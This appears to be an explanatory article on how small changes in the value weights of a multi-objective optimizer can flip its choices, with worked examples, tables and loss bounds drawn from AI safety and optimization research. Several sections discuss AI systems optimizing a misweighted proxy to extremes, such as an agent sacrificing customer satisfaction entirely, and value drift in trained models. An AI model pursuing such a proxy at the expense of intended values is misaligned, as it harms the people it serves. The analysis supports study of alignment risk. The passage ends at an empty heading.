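# How small shifts in value weights can change the choices of stronger optimizers

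## Weighted values and the claim that small shifts are amplified

An AI system that serves several values needs a way to trade them off. A common method is to give each value a numerical weight, combine the weighted values into a single score, and pick the option that scores highest. Designers can leave out a value, or they can include the right values but get the weights slightly wrong. The weights can also shift after the system goes into use. According to one argument in AI safety, even a slight error in the weights can switch the system's choice from one extreme option to another, and the switch is bigger or more abrupt in a more capable system.

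The argument is part of a longer discussion of whether human value is "fragile", a term that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in this sense in 2009. The worry is that optimizing the world for a slightly altered version of human values would produce a world of little worth by the original values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a type of *proxy*, an objective that a system optimizes in place of the intended one. Their "tradeoff proxies" include every attribute that humans care about, but trade one for another at a different rate. If humans value a world at 2a + b, where a and b are amounts of two goods, the proxy might value it at a + 2b. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which may end up sacrificing satisfaction completely.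 They prove that harmful tradeoff proxies exist under certain conditions, and leave open how often training would produce one.

### Scores, weights and corners

A *value score* is how well an option does on one value, and a *value weight* is a number for how much that value counts against the others. An option's *weighted sum* is the total of its value scores, each multiplied by its weight. The usual convention for weights comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from several reward signals at once. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes this convention, in which no weight is negative and all the weights add up to 1. Each weight is then a share, so one value can gain weight only if another loses it. The weights don't have to add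 up to 1, though. Weights of 51 and 49 produce the same choices as 0.51 and 0.49, because every option's weighted sum is 100 times larger and the ranking stays the same.

Take an agent with 100 hours to divide between two projects, A and B. Each hour yields one unit of that project's value. If the agent spends a hours on A, it has 100 − a left for B, and with weights of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B the weighted sum is

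0.51 × a + 0.49 × (100 − a) = 49 + 0.02 × a.

Every hour moved from B to A adds 0.02 to the total. Because this small gain never shrinks, the agent does best by moving all the hours to A. If the weights are swapped, the total becomes 51 − 0.02 × a. Every hour on A then lowers the total by 0.02, so all 100 hours go to B.

| How the agent spends 100 hours | Weights 0.51 (A), 0.49 (B) | Weights 0.50, 0.50 | Weights 0.49 (A), 0.51 (B) |
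|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Half on each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All on B | 49 | 50 | 51 |

The middle column shows the *switching point*, a setting of the weights at which two options tie, so a slight change in the weights can determine which is chosen. A *jump* is a large change in the chosen option caused by a small change in the weights.

A picture helps to explain why the even split never comes out ahead. Plot the value score on A along one axis and the value score on B along the other. The combinations that the agent is able to bring about make up the *feasible set*. Here it is a triangle, because the agent may also leave hours idle, and its tips are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (0, 0). Each tip is a *corner*, an extreme point that is not a mixture of other feasible points. The even split, (50, 50), is such a mixture: it lies halfway between all-A and all-B. Its weighted sum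 therefore lies halfway between theirs, and an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger of them. So when the feasible set has straight edges, some corner is always among the best options. (When the edges curve, the best choice may slide gradually instead.)

A *reweighting* changes only the weights, without adding, removing or redefining any value. *Omission*, leaving a value out altogether, is equivalent to giving it weight zero. The units must also stay fixed, because a weight has meaning only relative to the unit of its score. If someone starts counting B's output in half-units, every score on B doubles, and B's weight must fall from 0.49 to 0.245, with A's still at 0.51, to keep the agent's choices the same.

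The distinction between reweighting and other changes in values also exists outside AI. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in the priority of values from the arrival of new values and from changes in what a value means. In its example, car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, then gradually shifted towards cyclists and pedestrians. Both concerns stayed relevant, but their relative importance changed. The paper acknowledges that the same history could also be described as a new specification of a single value, safety. Whether a change counts as a reweighting therefore depends partly on how finely one lists the values.

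### How the weights could move after deployment

In some systems the value weights are an explicit input, so editing them changes the system's priorities directly. The agents that de las Heras Molins and colleagues discuss receive a set of weights along with their observations and can adapt to new ones partway through a task without retraining. Language models have no such input. Researchers have to infer a model's priorities from its answers, and a change in the answers could come from a shift in value weights or from something else. The evidence on language models is therefore suggestive at best.

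Further training is the most obvious way for a model's priorities to shift. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows models through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, set the models' value profile, which then persisted. Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, hardly changed this profile with widely used datasets, because the two answers in a pair expressed similar values. It could override the profile when the pairs were synthetic and expressed sharply different values.

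The effect was plainer in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers deliberately put the imbalance into the training data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers, and trained three open-weight models on corpora in which one group's answers made up anything from 0 to 100 percent. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers leaned further than the corpus did, under all five training sequences. Counting only the most probable answer would make a model that leans slightly towards one group on every question look unanimous, but the models still leaned further than the corpus when the researchers compared full distributions of answers. The effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The study concerns amplification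 between training data and answers, whereas the argument about weights concerns amplification between priorities and choices. Siding with a group's majority is also only loosely related to having a value weight.

Memory offers a second route. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep learning in use by revising what they have stored while the base model stays unchanged. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how these revisions can exaggerate a preference. An agent notes that a user likes mildly spicy food, and repeated summaries turn the note into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the preference belongs to the user, but it shows the relevant kind of change, in which a preference keeps the same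 object and only its intensity changes.

The evidence on reflection, in which a system examines and revises its own priorities, is partly reassuring. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which models repeatedly revised themselves. Three values appeared in a majority of every model's runs, and no model developed a value oriented towards deception or power-seeking. The paper warns that stable statements do not guarantee stable behaviour. Counting the values a model embraces also gives little information about how heavily it weighs them against each other, so the count could stay the same even if the weights changed a good deal. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) placed short value statements in the instructions of coding agents that improve a program over many rounds. When the agents could revise those values, the gap in performance between the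 best and worst starting values narrowed, which if anything suggests damping rather than amplification.

A model's priorities may also shift without any revision. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked the same ten values in an abstract questionnaire and in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave relatively more priority to pragmatic, personal values and less to abstract, system-oriented ones. Some of that difference may come from the different question formats. But a developer who checks a model's priorities with a questionnaire before release cannot assume that the same priorities will guide its choices afterwards.

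### The amplification argument

A drifting weight would be a minor nuisance if small drifts had small effects. The argument that they do not has four premises:

1. The system maximises a weighted sum of its values.
2. The best options lie at corners of the feasible set.
3. A small reweighting can cross a switching point.
4. Stronger optimization makes the resulting change larger or sharper.

Therefore, a minor reprioritization in a more capable system has outsized consequences.

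Premise 1 is often true of systems that engineers build around explicit rewards. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call linear weights "ubiquitous" in their field, but note that a weighted sum cannot enforce a strict ranking of objectives and cannot reach some of the available trade-offs. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many methods described in quite different terms also rest on weighted sums. It is an open question whether a trained language model maximises anything like a weighted sum.

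Premise 2 also holds beyond the example with the hours. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Each policy has a record of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The records of all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid, whose corners all come from policies that never randomise. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries in its record, so finding the best policy is the same kind of problem as the 100-hour problem, but in many more dimensions. In a small case with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues show that the best policy moves from one corner to another (it "snaps to a different endpoint") once the angle between two reward functions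 passes a threshold.

According to premise 3, a small reweighting *can* cross a switching point, but it need not. If the weights in the example change from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.78 and 0.22, the shift is as large as before, yet all 100 hours stay with A. The premises therefore support the conclusion that a minor reprioritization can have outsized consequences. Showing that it does, or usually will, requires a reason to think that the weights are close to a switching point and that the options on either side of it differ greatly. De las Heras Molins and colleagues observe that the best policies for two similar sets of weights often share some structure, which is a mild reason to expect the opposite. The exact conditions for a jump depend on the shape of the feasible set.

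Premise 4 contains two different claims, which "larger" and "sharper" distinguish fairly well. A stronger agent may be able to bring about more. If the agent has 1,000 hours, the same reweighting moves 1,000 hours from A to B, so the change is larger. Alternatively, a stronger agent may have the same options but pick among them more reliably. *Selection strength*, written k, measures this reliability. Cross and colleagues use a number of this kind in their definition of an optimizer. At k = 0, the scores have no influence on the outcome, and as k grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes. With a low k, the difference between 51 and 49 has little effect, so the agent behaves nearly the same before and after the weights swap. With a very high k, the agent almost always chooses A before the swap and B after it, so the change is sharper even though neither option has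 grown.

### Outsized in what respect?

The conclusion is easy to misread because "outsized" can refer to behaviour, loss or harm. The change in behaviour in the example is as large as possible, since every hour goes to a different use. *Loss* is how much worse the new choice is than the best available one, measured by the old weights unless another standard is named. The loss here is small, because the total falls only from 51 to 49, and the same change raises the total from 49 to 51 under the new weights. Calling the change a loss therefore depends on a view about which weights were right, and it may be a correction if the old ones were mistaken.

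A small change in behaviour can also make the outcome much worse. In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a junction. Humans rate the outcome at 0.7 if only the second train turns, and at 0.0 if both trains turn, because then they crash. The two outcomes differ in the position of one switch. The example does not involve any change in weights.

A small fall in the weighted sum can accompany serious harm to particular people. Suppose that project A supplies medicine to one town and project B to another. When the weights swap, the first town loses its entire supply, but the weighted sum falls by only two points because the second town's gain offsets almost all of the loss, even though the first town gets none of that gain. A weighted sum reflects who is harmed only if fairness, or something like it, is already one of the values.

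## When the best choice jumps and when it moves gradually

A small reweighting may move all 100 hours, a few of them or none, depending on the agent's options and on how much each extra hour counts. The straight trade-off between projects A and B is an extreme case, because an hour moved from A always adds exactly one unit to B. With other trade-offs, the best choice may stay the same after a reweighting or change gradually.

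### Why corners win, and at which weights

The 100-hour example had a corner among its best options, and so does every bounded feasible set with flat sides. Mathematicians call such a set a *polytope*: a triangle and a cube are polytopes, but a disc is not. Every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners. In the triangle from the example, the point (30, 50) consists of 30 percent all-A, 50 percent all-B and 20 percent idleness. A weighted sum is *linear*, which means that the score of a mixture is the same mixture of the corners' scores. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the score of this point is

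0.3 × 51 + 0.5 × 49 + 0.2 × 0 = 39.8.

As with the even split, this average cannot exceed the largest score in it, which here is all-A's 51. This is true for any number of values.

Here the options stay fixed and the weights vary, with weight w on A and 1 − w on B. An option that scores a on A and b on B has a weighted sum of w × a + (1 − w) × b. Plotted against w, this sum is a straight line from b at w = 0 to a at w = 1. At each weight, the agent picks the option with the highest line. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so an option that falls behind a rival as w rises never overtakes that rival again. If an option is best anywhere, it is best over one unbroken range of weights, and the switching points are the ends of these ranges.

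Suppose the agent must choose among three ready-made plans. Two are the pure options, (100, 0) and (0, 100). The third is a compromise that scores 60 on each value, because some of the work serves both projects.

| A's weight | All-A (100, 0) | Compromise (60, 60) | All-B (0, 100) | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 61 | 60 | 39 | All-A |
| 0.59 | 59 | 60 | 41 | Compromise |
| 0.51 | 51 | 60 | 49 | Compromise |
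| 0.49 | 49 | 60 | 51 | Compromise |
| 0.41 | 41 | 60 | 59 | Compromise |
| 0.39 | 39 | 60 | 61 | All-B |

The compromise wins as long as A's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the reweighting from 0.51 to 0.49, which redirected every hour before, now changes nothing. Small shifts now change the choice near 0.4 and 0.6 instead. If A's weight falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the agent switches from all-A to the compromise. The distance between those two options is about 72 units when one plots the two value scores against each other, compared with 141 between the pure options. A better compromise wins over a wider range of weights, while one that scored only 51 on each value would win only between 0.49 and 0.51.

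Exact ties between options with different value scores are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that at almost every set of positive weights, all the best options have the same value scores. With two values, the exceptions are at most countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the feasible set. Weights can still be close enough to a tie for a small reweighting to cross it, though. If A's weight were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a drop of 0.02 would cross a switching point at 0.5 about one time in fifty. Real weights are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a designer who thinks that two values matter about equally will start close to 0.5.

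### Compromises that never win

Now suppose that the projects share no work, and that an agent that serves both wastes 10 of its 100 hours switching between them. The compromise then scores 45 on each value, so its weighted sum is 45 at every weight. One of the pure options always has a weighted sum of at least 50, because w and 1 − w cannot both be less than one half, so no weights make the compromise the best choice.

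The compromise may still be a sensible plan. It is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, which means that no other plan on the list does better on one value without doing worse on the other. The value scores of all the efficient options make up the *frontier*. Here the frontier has a dent, because the compromise lies below the straight line between the pure options, and maximising a weighted sum never selects an option in the dent. Engineers have long known about this problem. A standard way to map a frontier is to maximise or minimise a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights, and Das and Dennis (1997) examined the failings of this technique in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*.

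*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) draws on earlier work in multi-objective reinforcement learning to list practical limits of linear methods, including that they miss balanced solutions and that "small changes in the preference values cause huge changes in the policy". A dent produces both problems. No option inside it can win, so the agent jumps from one rim to the other in a single step, whether the compromise scores 45, 10 or 0.

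An agent that tosses a fair coin between the pure options scores 50 on each value on average, which beats the compromise's 45 and 45. If only averages matter, the compromise is then no longer efficient, and mixtures fill the dent up to the straight line. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. When agents may randomise, the attainable combinations of value scores form a polytope, and every efficient policy is a best choice at some positive weights, whereas some efficient policies are never a best choice without randomisation.

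The best choice still jumps when the agent can randomise between actions. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two ties with the pure actions at equal weights, where the best choice switches, but one of the pure actions is better than any mixture at all other weights. Randomising also balances the results only on average. If the projects supply medicine to two towns, a coin toss sends all of it to one of them, whereas the plan that scores 45 and 45 supplies both for certain.

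### From single choices to policies

An agent that acts over many steps follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, rather than picking a pair of scores from a list. The geometric argument seems to fail here because the expected total reward is generally not linear in those probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a five-state example in which the total depends on the product of two probabilities, one for each of two successive decisions.

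The geometry returns if one describes a policy by its record of how often it takes each action in each state. The technical name for this table is the *occupancy measure*. Its entry for state s and action a is

the sum, over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^t × (the probability that the agent is in s at step t and takes a).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, successive steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which sum to 10.

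Not every table is feasible, because an agent must reach a state to spend time in it. Grand-Clément writes this condition as one equation per state, which sets the discounted time in the state equal to the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it from all states and actions. These equations are linear in the table's entries, and the tables that satisfy them with no negative entries form a polytope. Dividing each entry of such a table by the total time in its state gives a policy that produces the table.

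The corners of this polytope, as in the result of Karwowski and colleagues, come from policies that never randomise, or *deterministic* policies. To see why, take a policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes right in a state that it visits. Its table is a mixture of two others: the table of the policy that always goes left there and the table of the policy that always goes right, with the behaviour in every other state unchanged. A mixture of two different tables cannot be a corner. (The proportions of the mixture may differ from the policy's own probabilities, because going left may bring the agent back to the same state sooner.)

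Expected reward is a weighted sum of the table's entries, so it is linear on this polytope. If each value has its own reward function, each value score is linear too, and so is their weighted sum. The argument about corners then applies, so for any weights at least one deterministic policy is optimal.

A small example from Grand-Clément's notes, slightly adapted, shows the jump in a sequential setting. An agent alternates between a home state and one of two other states. At home it takes the first action with probability x. The first action leads to a state that serves value A and yields a reward of w, and the second leads to a state that serves value B and yields 1 − w. Starting from home, the expected discounted total is

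γ × (x × w + (1 − x) × (1 − w)) / (1 − γ²).

The original uses the same formula, but with the chance that the first action reaches a good state in place of w. The best x is 1 if w is above one half and 0 if w is below it. If w is exactly one half, every x is equally good. Changing w from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore reverses the agent's decision on every visit home.

In larger environments, the two policies on either side of a switching point typically differ in only one state. The switch may matter little if the agent seldom visits that state or if both actions lead to much the same place. It can also change nearly everything that follows, if the state is a fork that the agent passes early on. So although the polytope always has corners, neighbouring corners may be close together.

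The theory above applies to exactly optimal policies, and a trained network may respond less to changes in the weights than it predicts. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes networks that receive the weights as an input but collapse to a safe average behaviour that doesn't change with them. The paper proposes a training penalty that ties the difference between two behaviours to the difference between their weights, so that nearby weights should lead to somewhat, but not wildly, different behaviour.

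### The best score cannot jump

The best attainable score varies continuously with the weights, even where the best choice jumps. This follows from Berge's maximum theorem, which applies if the feasible set is bounded and includes its own edges, and if the score varies continuously with the option and the weights.

On the straight frontier, the best score is 51 when A's weight is 0.51, 50 at 0.50, and 51 again at 0.49. Plotted against A's weight, the best score forms an unbroken V, and the choice jumps at the kink at the bottom. With weighted sums, each option's score is a straight line with slope a − b, its A score minus its B score, and the best score at each weight is the height of the highest line. The slope is therefore 100 while all-A is best and −100 while all-B is best. Adding the plan that scores (60, 60) puts a level stretch between the two arms of the V and replaces the sharp kink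 with two milder ones.

Berge's theorem also implies that as the weights approach a limit, the best options along the way can converge only to an option that is also best at the limit. The options on the two sides of a jump must therefore tie at the switching point. If exactly one option is best at *every* weight, the choice must move continuously, because there is never a second option to jump to. Klemenc and Scagliotti's result does not guarantee this, since it establishes a unique combination of best value scores only at *almost* every weight. On the straight frontier, the one exception is at equal weights, where the entire jump takes place.

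### Curved frontiers

Suppose the frontier is a quarter-circle of radius 100 from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the agent can also reach any point inside it. Splitting the effort is now attractive, because the midpoint of the arc scores about 71 on each value. Combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best point is where that line, moved outwards as far as possible, still touches the arc. It touches at a single point, where the two scores are in the same proportion as the weights.

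The arc has no switching point. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best point is about (72.1, 69.3). Swapping the weights moves it to about (69.3, 72.1), a shift of about 4 units, compared with 141 on the straight frontier.

A smooth frontier can still be nearly as sensitive to the weights as a straight one if it curves only slightly. On a circular arc, the choice moves by roughly the radius times the change in the direction of the weights, which is 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees) for this reweighting. A much flatter arc between the same two endpoints, with a radius of 1,000, bulges only 2.5 units beyond the straight line in the middle, and the same reweighting moves the choice along it by about 40 units.

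The same effect appears when engineers map frontiers in topology optimization, a method for computing where the material in a structure should go. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that a weighted sum selects points by the slope of the frontier, so evenly spaced weights produce points that crowd together where the frontier curves most sharply. The points are far apart on the flatter stretches, so a small change in weights there moves the choice a long way. The study also found irregularities that it attributes to the solver. The problem has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and slightly different weights could lead the solver to a different one. An imperfect optimizer may therefore jump between solutions even where a perfect one would move gradually.

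Two recent papers give general conditions for gradual movement, both in terms of objectives to minimise instead of scores to maximise. Under the assumptions of *SURF* (2026), each weight has exactly one best solution, and the solution moves *Lipschitz-continuously*, which means it moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weight. *SURFACE* (2026) proves that every set of weights has a unique solution if, after a smooth change of variables, all the objectives are strongly convex, which roughly means that they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. These results rule out a jump in the strict sense. They don't rule out a large move from a small change in weight unless the fixed multiple is small, and on a nearly flat frontier it is large.

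The choice can also move gradually on a frontier with corners. If 101 equally spaced corners on the quarter-circle are joined by straight edges, some corner is best at every weight, but changing the weight from 0.51 to 0.49 crosses only two switching points and moves the choice by about 3 units in total. An environment with 10 states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, so a frontier with many small edges is at least possible in sequential problems.

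The shape of the frontier affects *average* sensitivity less than these examples suggest. If A's weight rises from 0 to 1 in 50 steps of 0.02, A's score in the best option never falls. (*SURF* proves this for its smooth case, and for weighted sums in general it follows from the fact that the highest line only gets steeper.) The score starts at 0 and ends at 100, so the average step adds 2 points on any frontier that connects the two pure options. On the straight frontier, a single step adds all 100 points, provided that the agent picks a corner in a tie. With the plan that scores (60, 60), one step adds 60 points and another adds 40. On the quarter-circle, the largest step adds a little over 3 points. The shape determines whether the effect is spread across all the weights or concentrated at a few of them. For the amplification argument, large jumps therefore come with long ranges of weights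 where the choice stays the same.

### Diminishing returns

Gradual movement does not require a curved set of options. The agent may be free to divide its 100 hours in any way, as in the original example, but count each additional hour on a project for less than the one before. A standard formula for this gives value i a contribution of

w_i × x_i^(1−r) / (1 − r),

where x_i is the number of hours on its project and r controls how quickly the returns diminish. At r = 0, the formula is the plain weighted sum. At r = 1 it would divide by zero, and w_i × log(x_i) takes its place.

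The best split follows from comparing the last hour on each project. One more hour on project i adds about w_i / x_i^r. If an extra hour were worth more on A than on B, the agent would gain by moving some time to A. At the best split the two amounts are therefore equal, and rearranging the equation gives

x_A / x_B = (w_A / w_B)^(1/r).

The agent divides its hours in proportion to w_i^(1/r). When r is small, the exponent is large and magnifies even slight differences between the weights.

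| r | Hours on A at weights 0.51 (A), 0.49 (B) | Hours on A after the swap | Hours that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 0.1 | about 60 | about 40 | about 20 |
| 0.01 | about 98 | about 2 | about 96 |
| 0 (weighted sum) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

This reweighting moves about 2/r hours, until r is so small that the agent starts to run out of hours to move. For every r above zero, the choice changes continuously with the weights. But at r = 0.01, an observer who saw only the behaviour before and after the swap would have trouble distinguishing the change from a jump.

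The quarter-circle is the special case r = 0.5, where each value grows with the square root of its hours. If we score each value as 10 times that square root, the squares of the two scores always add up to 10,000, which is the equation of a circle with radius 100. In this case, whether the returns diminish or the frontier curves depends on the units used to record the scores.

For a straight frontier, Klemenc and Scagliotti minimize a weighted sum of shortfalls instead of adding up scores. They measure each shortfall from the best attainable score on that value and raise it to a power p greater than 1. The resulting split has the same form as the one above, with p − 1 in place of r, so squaring the shortfalls gives the 51 to 49 split of the logarithmic case. A rule like this can also choose a plan that lies in a dent in the frontier. The plan that scored 45 on each value falls short by 55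 on both, and with squared shortfalls it beats the two pure options as long as A's weight is between about 0.30 and 0.70.

With only three plans to choose from, the choice still jumps at 0.30 and 0.70. Diminishing returns make the choice change gradually only if there are intermediate options. Under any rule that always picks the highest score, an agent that must give an indivisible item to one of two people will either switch abruptly or never switch.

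Many of the things people value plausibly have diminishing returns. For example, the first doses of a medicine may go to the patients who need it most. But for the agent's choice to move gradually, the returns have to diminish in the objective that the agent maximises. If people care less about each additional unit but the agent's reward counts every unit equally, the agent moves everything at once, as the weighted-sum agent does. A designer can build diminishing returns into the reward. Some projects have increasing returns instead, since half a bridge is useless, and increasing returns favour the extremes even more strongly than constant returns do.

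### Which premise fails in each case

The compromise that scores (60, 60) does not contradict any of the argument's premises in general. It removes the switching point at 0.5, so premise 3, that a small reweighting can cross a switching point, is false for weights near 0.5 but still true near 0.4 and 0.6. All four premises still hold with the dented frontier and with randomising.

Premise 2, that the best options lie at corners, holds even on the curved frontier of the quarter-circle. Every point on the arc is a corner in the sense defined earlier, because none is a mixture of other feasible points. Premise 3 fails there, because no two points on the arc ever tie for best.

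Diminishing returns make one of the argument's premises false, and which one depends on how value scores are defined. If a value score is a number of hours, the agent no longer maximises a weighted sum of its value scores, so premise 1 is false. If a value score is the benefit that those hours bring, the agent does maximise a weighted sum, but over a curved frontier, so premise 3 is false. Either way, the strict form of the argument fails for any r above zero. Even so, at r = 0.01 the agent moves 96 of its 100 hours without crossing a switching point.

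## How much is lost when the choice jumps

Swapping the weights in the 100-hour example redirects every hour but loses only 2 of 51 points by the old weights, because the projects were nearly tied before the swap. Similarly, any small reweighting can only make the agent switch to an option that was already close behind the best one by the old weights, although how close depends on how much the two options' value scores differ.

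### A limit on the loss

Suppose the agent chooses option x under the old weights and option y under the new ones, and write x_A for x's score on value A, and so on. If the old weights are w_A and w_B, the loss is

loss = w_A × (x_A − y_A) + w_B × (x_B − y_B).

Under the new weights, v_A and v_B, option y scores at least as high as x. Its lead over x is what the agent gains by its new standard:

gain = v_A × (y_A − x_A) + v_B × (y_B − x_B).

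Adding the two equations gives

loss + gain = (w_A − v_A) × (x_A − y_A) + (w_B − v_B) × (x_B − y_B).

The loss and the gain add up to the change in each weight times the difference between the two options' scores on that value, summed over all the values. The gain can't be negative, so the loss is at most this sum. In the example, each weight changes by 0.02 and the two options' scores differ by 100 on each value, so the limit is 2 + 2 = 4 points. The actual loss is 2 points, and the gain is the other 2.

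The four points divide differently depending on where the switching point lies between the old and new weights. If A's weight falls from 0.52 to just below 0.50, the old weights give totals of 52 for all-A and 48 for all-B, so the loss is the full 4 points. If the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the loss is zero because the two projects were tied under the old weights.

The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the feasible set, so the limit also applies where the choice moves gradually. On the quarter-circle of radius 100, swapping the weights moves each score by about 2.8 points. The limit is about 0.11, and the actual loss is about 0.06 out of a best total of 70.7. A reweighting half as large moves the choice half as far, which cuts the loss to about a quarter. On the straight frontier, a reweighting from 0.505 to 0.495 still moves all 100 hours, so the loss only halves, from 2 points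 to 1. Jumps therefore cause larger losses than gradual changes, but on a fixed set of options, the loss from a jump still shrinks in proportion to the reweighting.

### Objectives that are close everywhere

In an online discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay about whether slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimization, one commenter gave a more general version of this argument. If a proxy is within e of the true objective on every option, then the option that maximizes the proxy has a true score at most 2e below the best. This is because the proxy can underrate the truly best option by at most e and overrate the agent's pick by at most e, and the agent's pick scores at least as high on the proxy as the truly best option does.

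In the 100-hour example, an option's old and new totals differ by 0.02 × (a − b), where a and b are its two value scores. That difference is at most 2 points, so e is 2 and the limit is again 4. The reply also applies to objectives that are not weighted sums.

The commenter concluded that proxies cause trouble only if they are far from the true objective on some options, typically ones unlike those where the approximation was good. It is hard to make a proxy close *everywhere*. A designer may check it on ordinary options and find it accurate to within 2 points, but the agent may still be able to reach options where the error is much larger. This can happen even if the proxy differs from the true objective only in its weights. With 100,000 hours to divide, the same change in the weights produces errors of up to 2,000 points. The totals have grown by the same factor, though, which suggests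 measuring the loss as a percentage.

### A limit in percentages

Suppose that no value score is negative, and that each weight changes by at most a fraction e of itself. (This e is a proportion, such as 0.04, whereas the e in the reply to Carlsmith is a number of points.) A weighted sum then consists of non-negative terms, each of which changes by at most the fraction e, so the sum does too. The rest of the proof has three steps:

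1. By the old weights, y scores at least 1/(1 + e) times its new total.
2. The new total of y is at least as high as the new total of x, because the agent chose y.
3. The new total of x is at least (1 − e) times its old total, which was the best attainable.

So the new choice keeps at least (1 − e)/(1 + e) of the best attainable total, measured by the old weights. In the 100-hour example, A's weight falls by 3.9 percent and B's rises by 4.1 percent, so this lower bound is about 92 percent. The agent actually keeps 49/51, or 96 percent.

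| Largest change in any weight | Share of the best total that the agent is sure to keep |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 98 percent |
| 4 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 percent | 82 percent |
| 25 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 percent |

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the feasible set, so the guarantee is the same for an agent with 100 hours as for one with a million. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For example, suppose both weights are 1, and the agent can have either 110 units of A or 90 units of B. If A's weight falls by 10 percent and B's rises by 10 percent, both options total 99. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of B keeps 90/110 of the best total, or 82 percent, as in the table.

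Only relative changes in the weights matter, since doubling all of them changes no choice. A slightly more general version of the proof takes the ratio of each new weight to its old one. Measured by the original weights, the new choice is guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction of the best possible value equal to the smallest ratio divided by the largest. This version is useful for drift that accumulates. If A's weight falls by 4 percent and B's rises by 4 percent ten times in a row, A's ends up at 66 percent of its original value and B's at 148 percent, so the guarantee drops to about 45 percent.

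The guarantee also applies to designers who don't know the right weights. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes someone whose true objective is a weighted sum of two features but who has no idea what the weights are, and so maximises the unweighted sum. If one feature counts twice as much as the other, this person keeps at least half of the best attainable total. Cross and colleagues use a proxy that replaces 2a + b with a + 2b. This is a large reweighting, even though the formulas look alike, because it halves one weight and doubles the other. The guarantee is therefore only a quarter of the best attainable total.

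### Benefits and harms that nearly cancel

The percentage guarantee requires non-negative scores, but many decisions involve harms. Suppose a project brings a benefit of 100K and a harm of 100K, where K is the scale of the project. The agent scores the project by multiplying the benefit by the benefit weight, then subtracting the harm times the harm weight. It can also decline the project, for a score of zero.

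With weights of 0.49 on benefit and 0.51 on harm, the project's total is 49K − 51K = −2K, so the agent declines. After the weights swap, the total is +2K and the agent accepts. By the old weights, accepting loses 2K, which is 2 points if K is 1 and 2,000 points if K is 1,000. If the agent can also choose the scale, it prefers no project before the swap and the largest one it can manage afterwards.

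The limit in points still applies, but here it is 4K, so it grows with the project. The percentage guarantee fails. The best attainable total was zero, and the new choice is below zero, even though each weight changed by only about 4 percent. This happens because the total is a small difference between two large terms. The swap changes each term by 2K, and together these changes are twice the 2K by which the project originally fell short.

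Counting *harm avoided* instead of harm would avoid negative scores. Declining the project then scores 100K on harm avoided and nothing on benefit, while accepting it scores the reverse. Under the old weights the totals are 51K and 49K, so the agent again keeps 96 percent. The loss is still 2K, and the percentage looks better only because the total now includes 51K of credit for leaving things as they were. Neth notes that in decision theory, adding a constant to a utility function normally doesn't change its meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary. A percentage of the best total is therefore informative only if zero represents something definite, such as nobody receiving any medicine.

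Neth measures the loss from maximising a proxy in two ways. "Ideal proxy loss" is measured against the best attainable outcome, as in the limits above, and "actual proxy loss" against the status quo. An agent that puts all its hours into project B has an ideal proxy loss of 2 points, but if nobody was working on A or B before, it improves on the status quo by 49 points. For the harmful project, declining is both the status quo and the best option, so an agent that accepts it has a loss of 2K on both measures and does worse, by the old weights, than if it had done nothing.

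### Weights that were small to begin with

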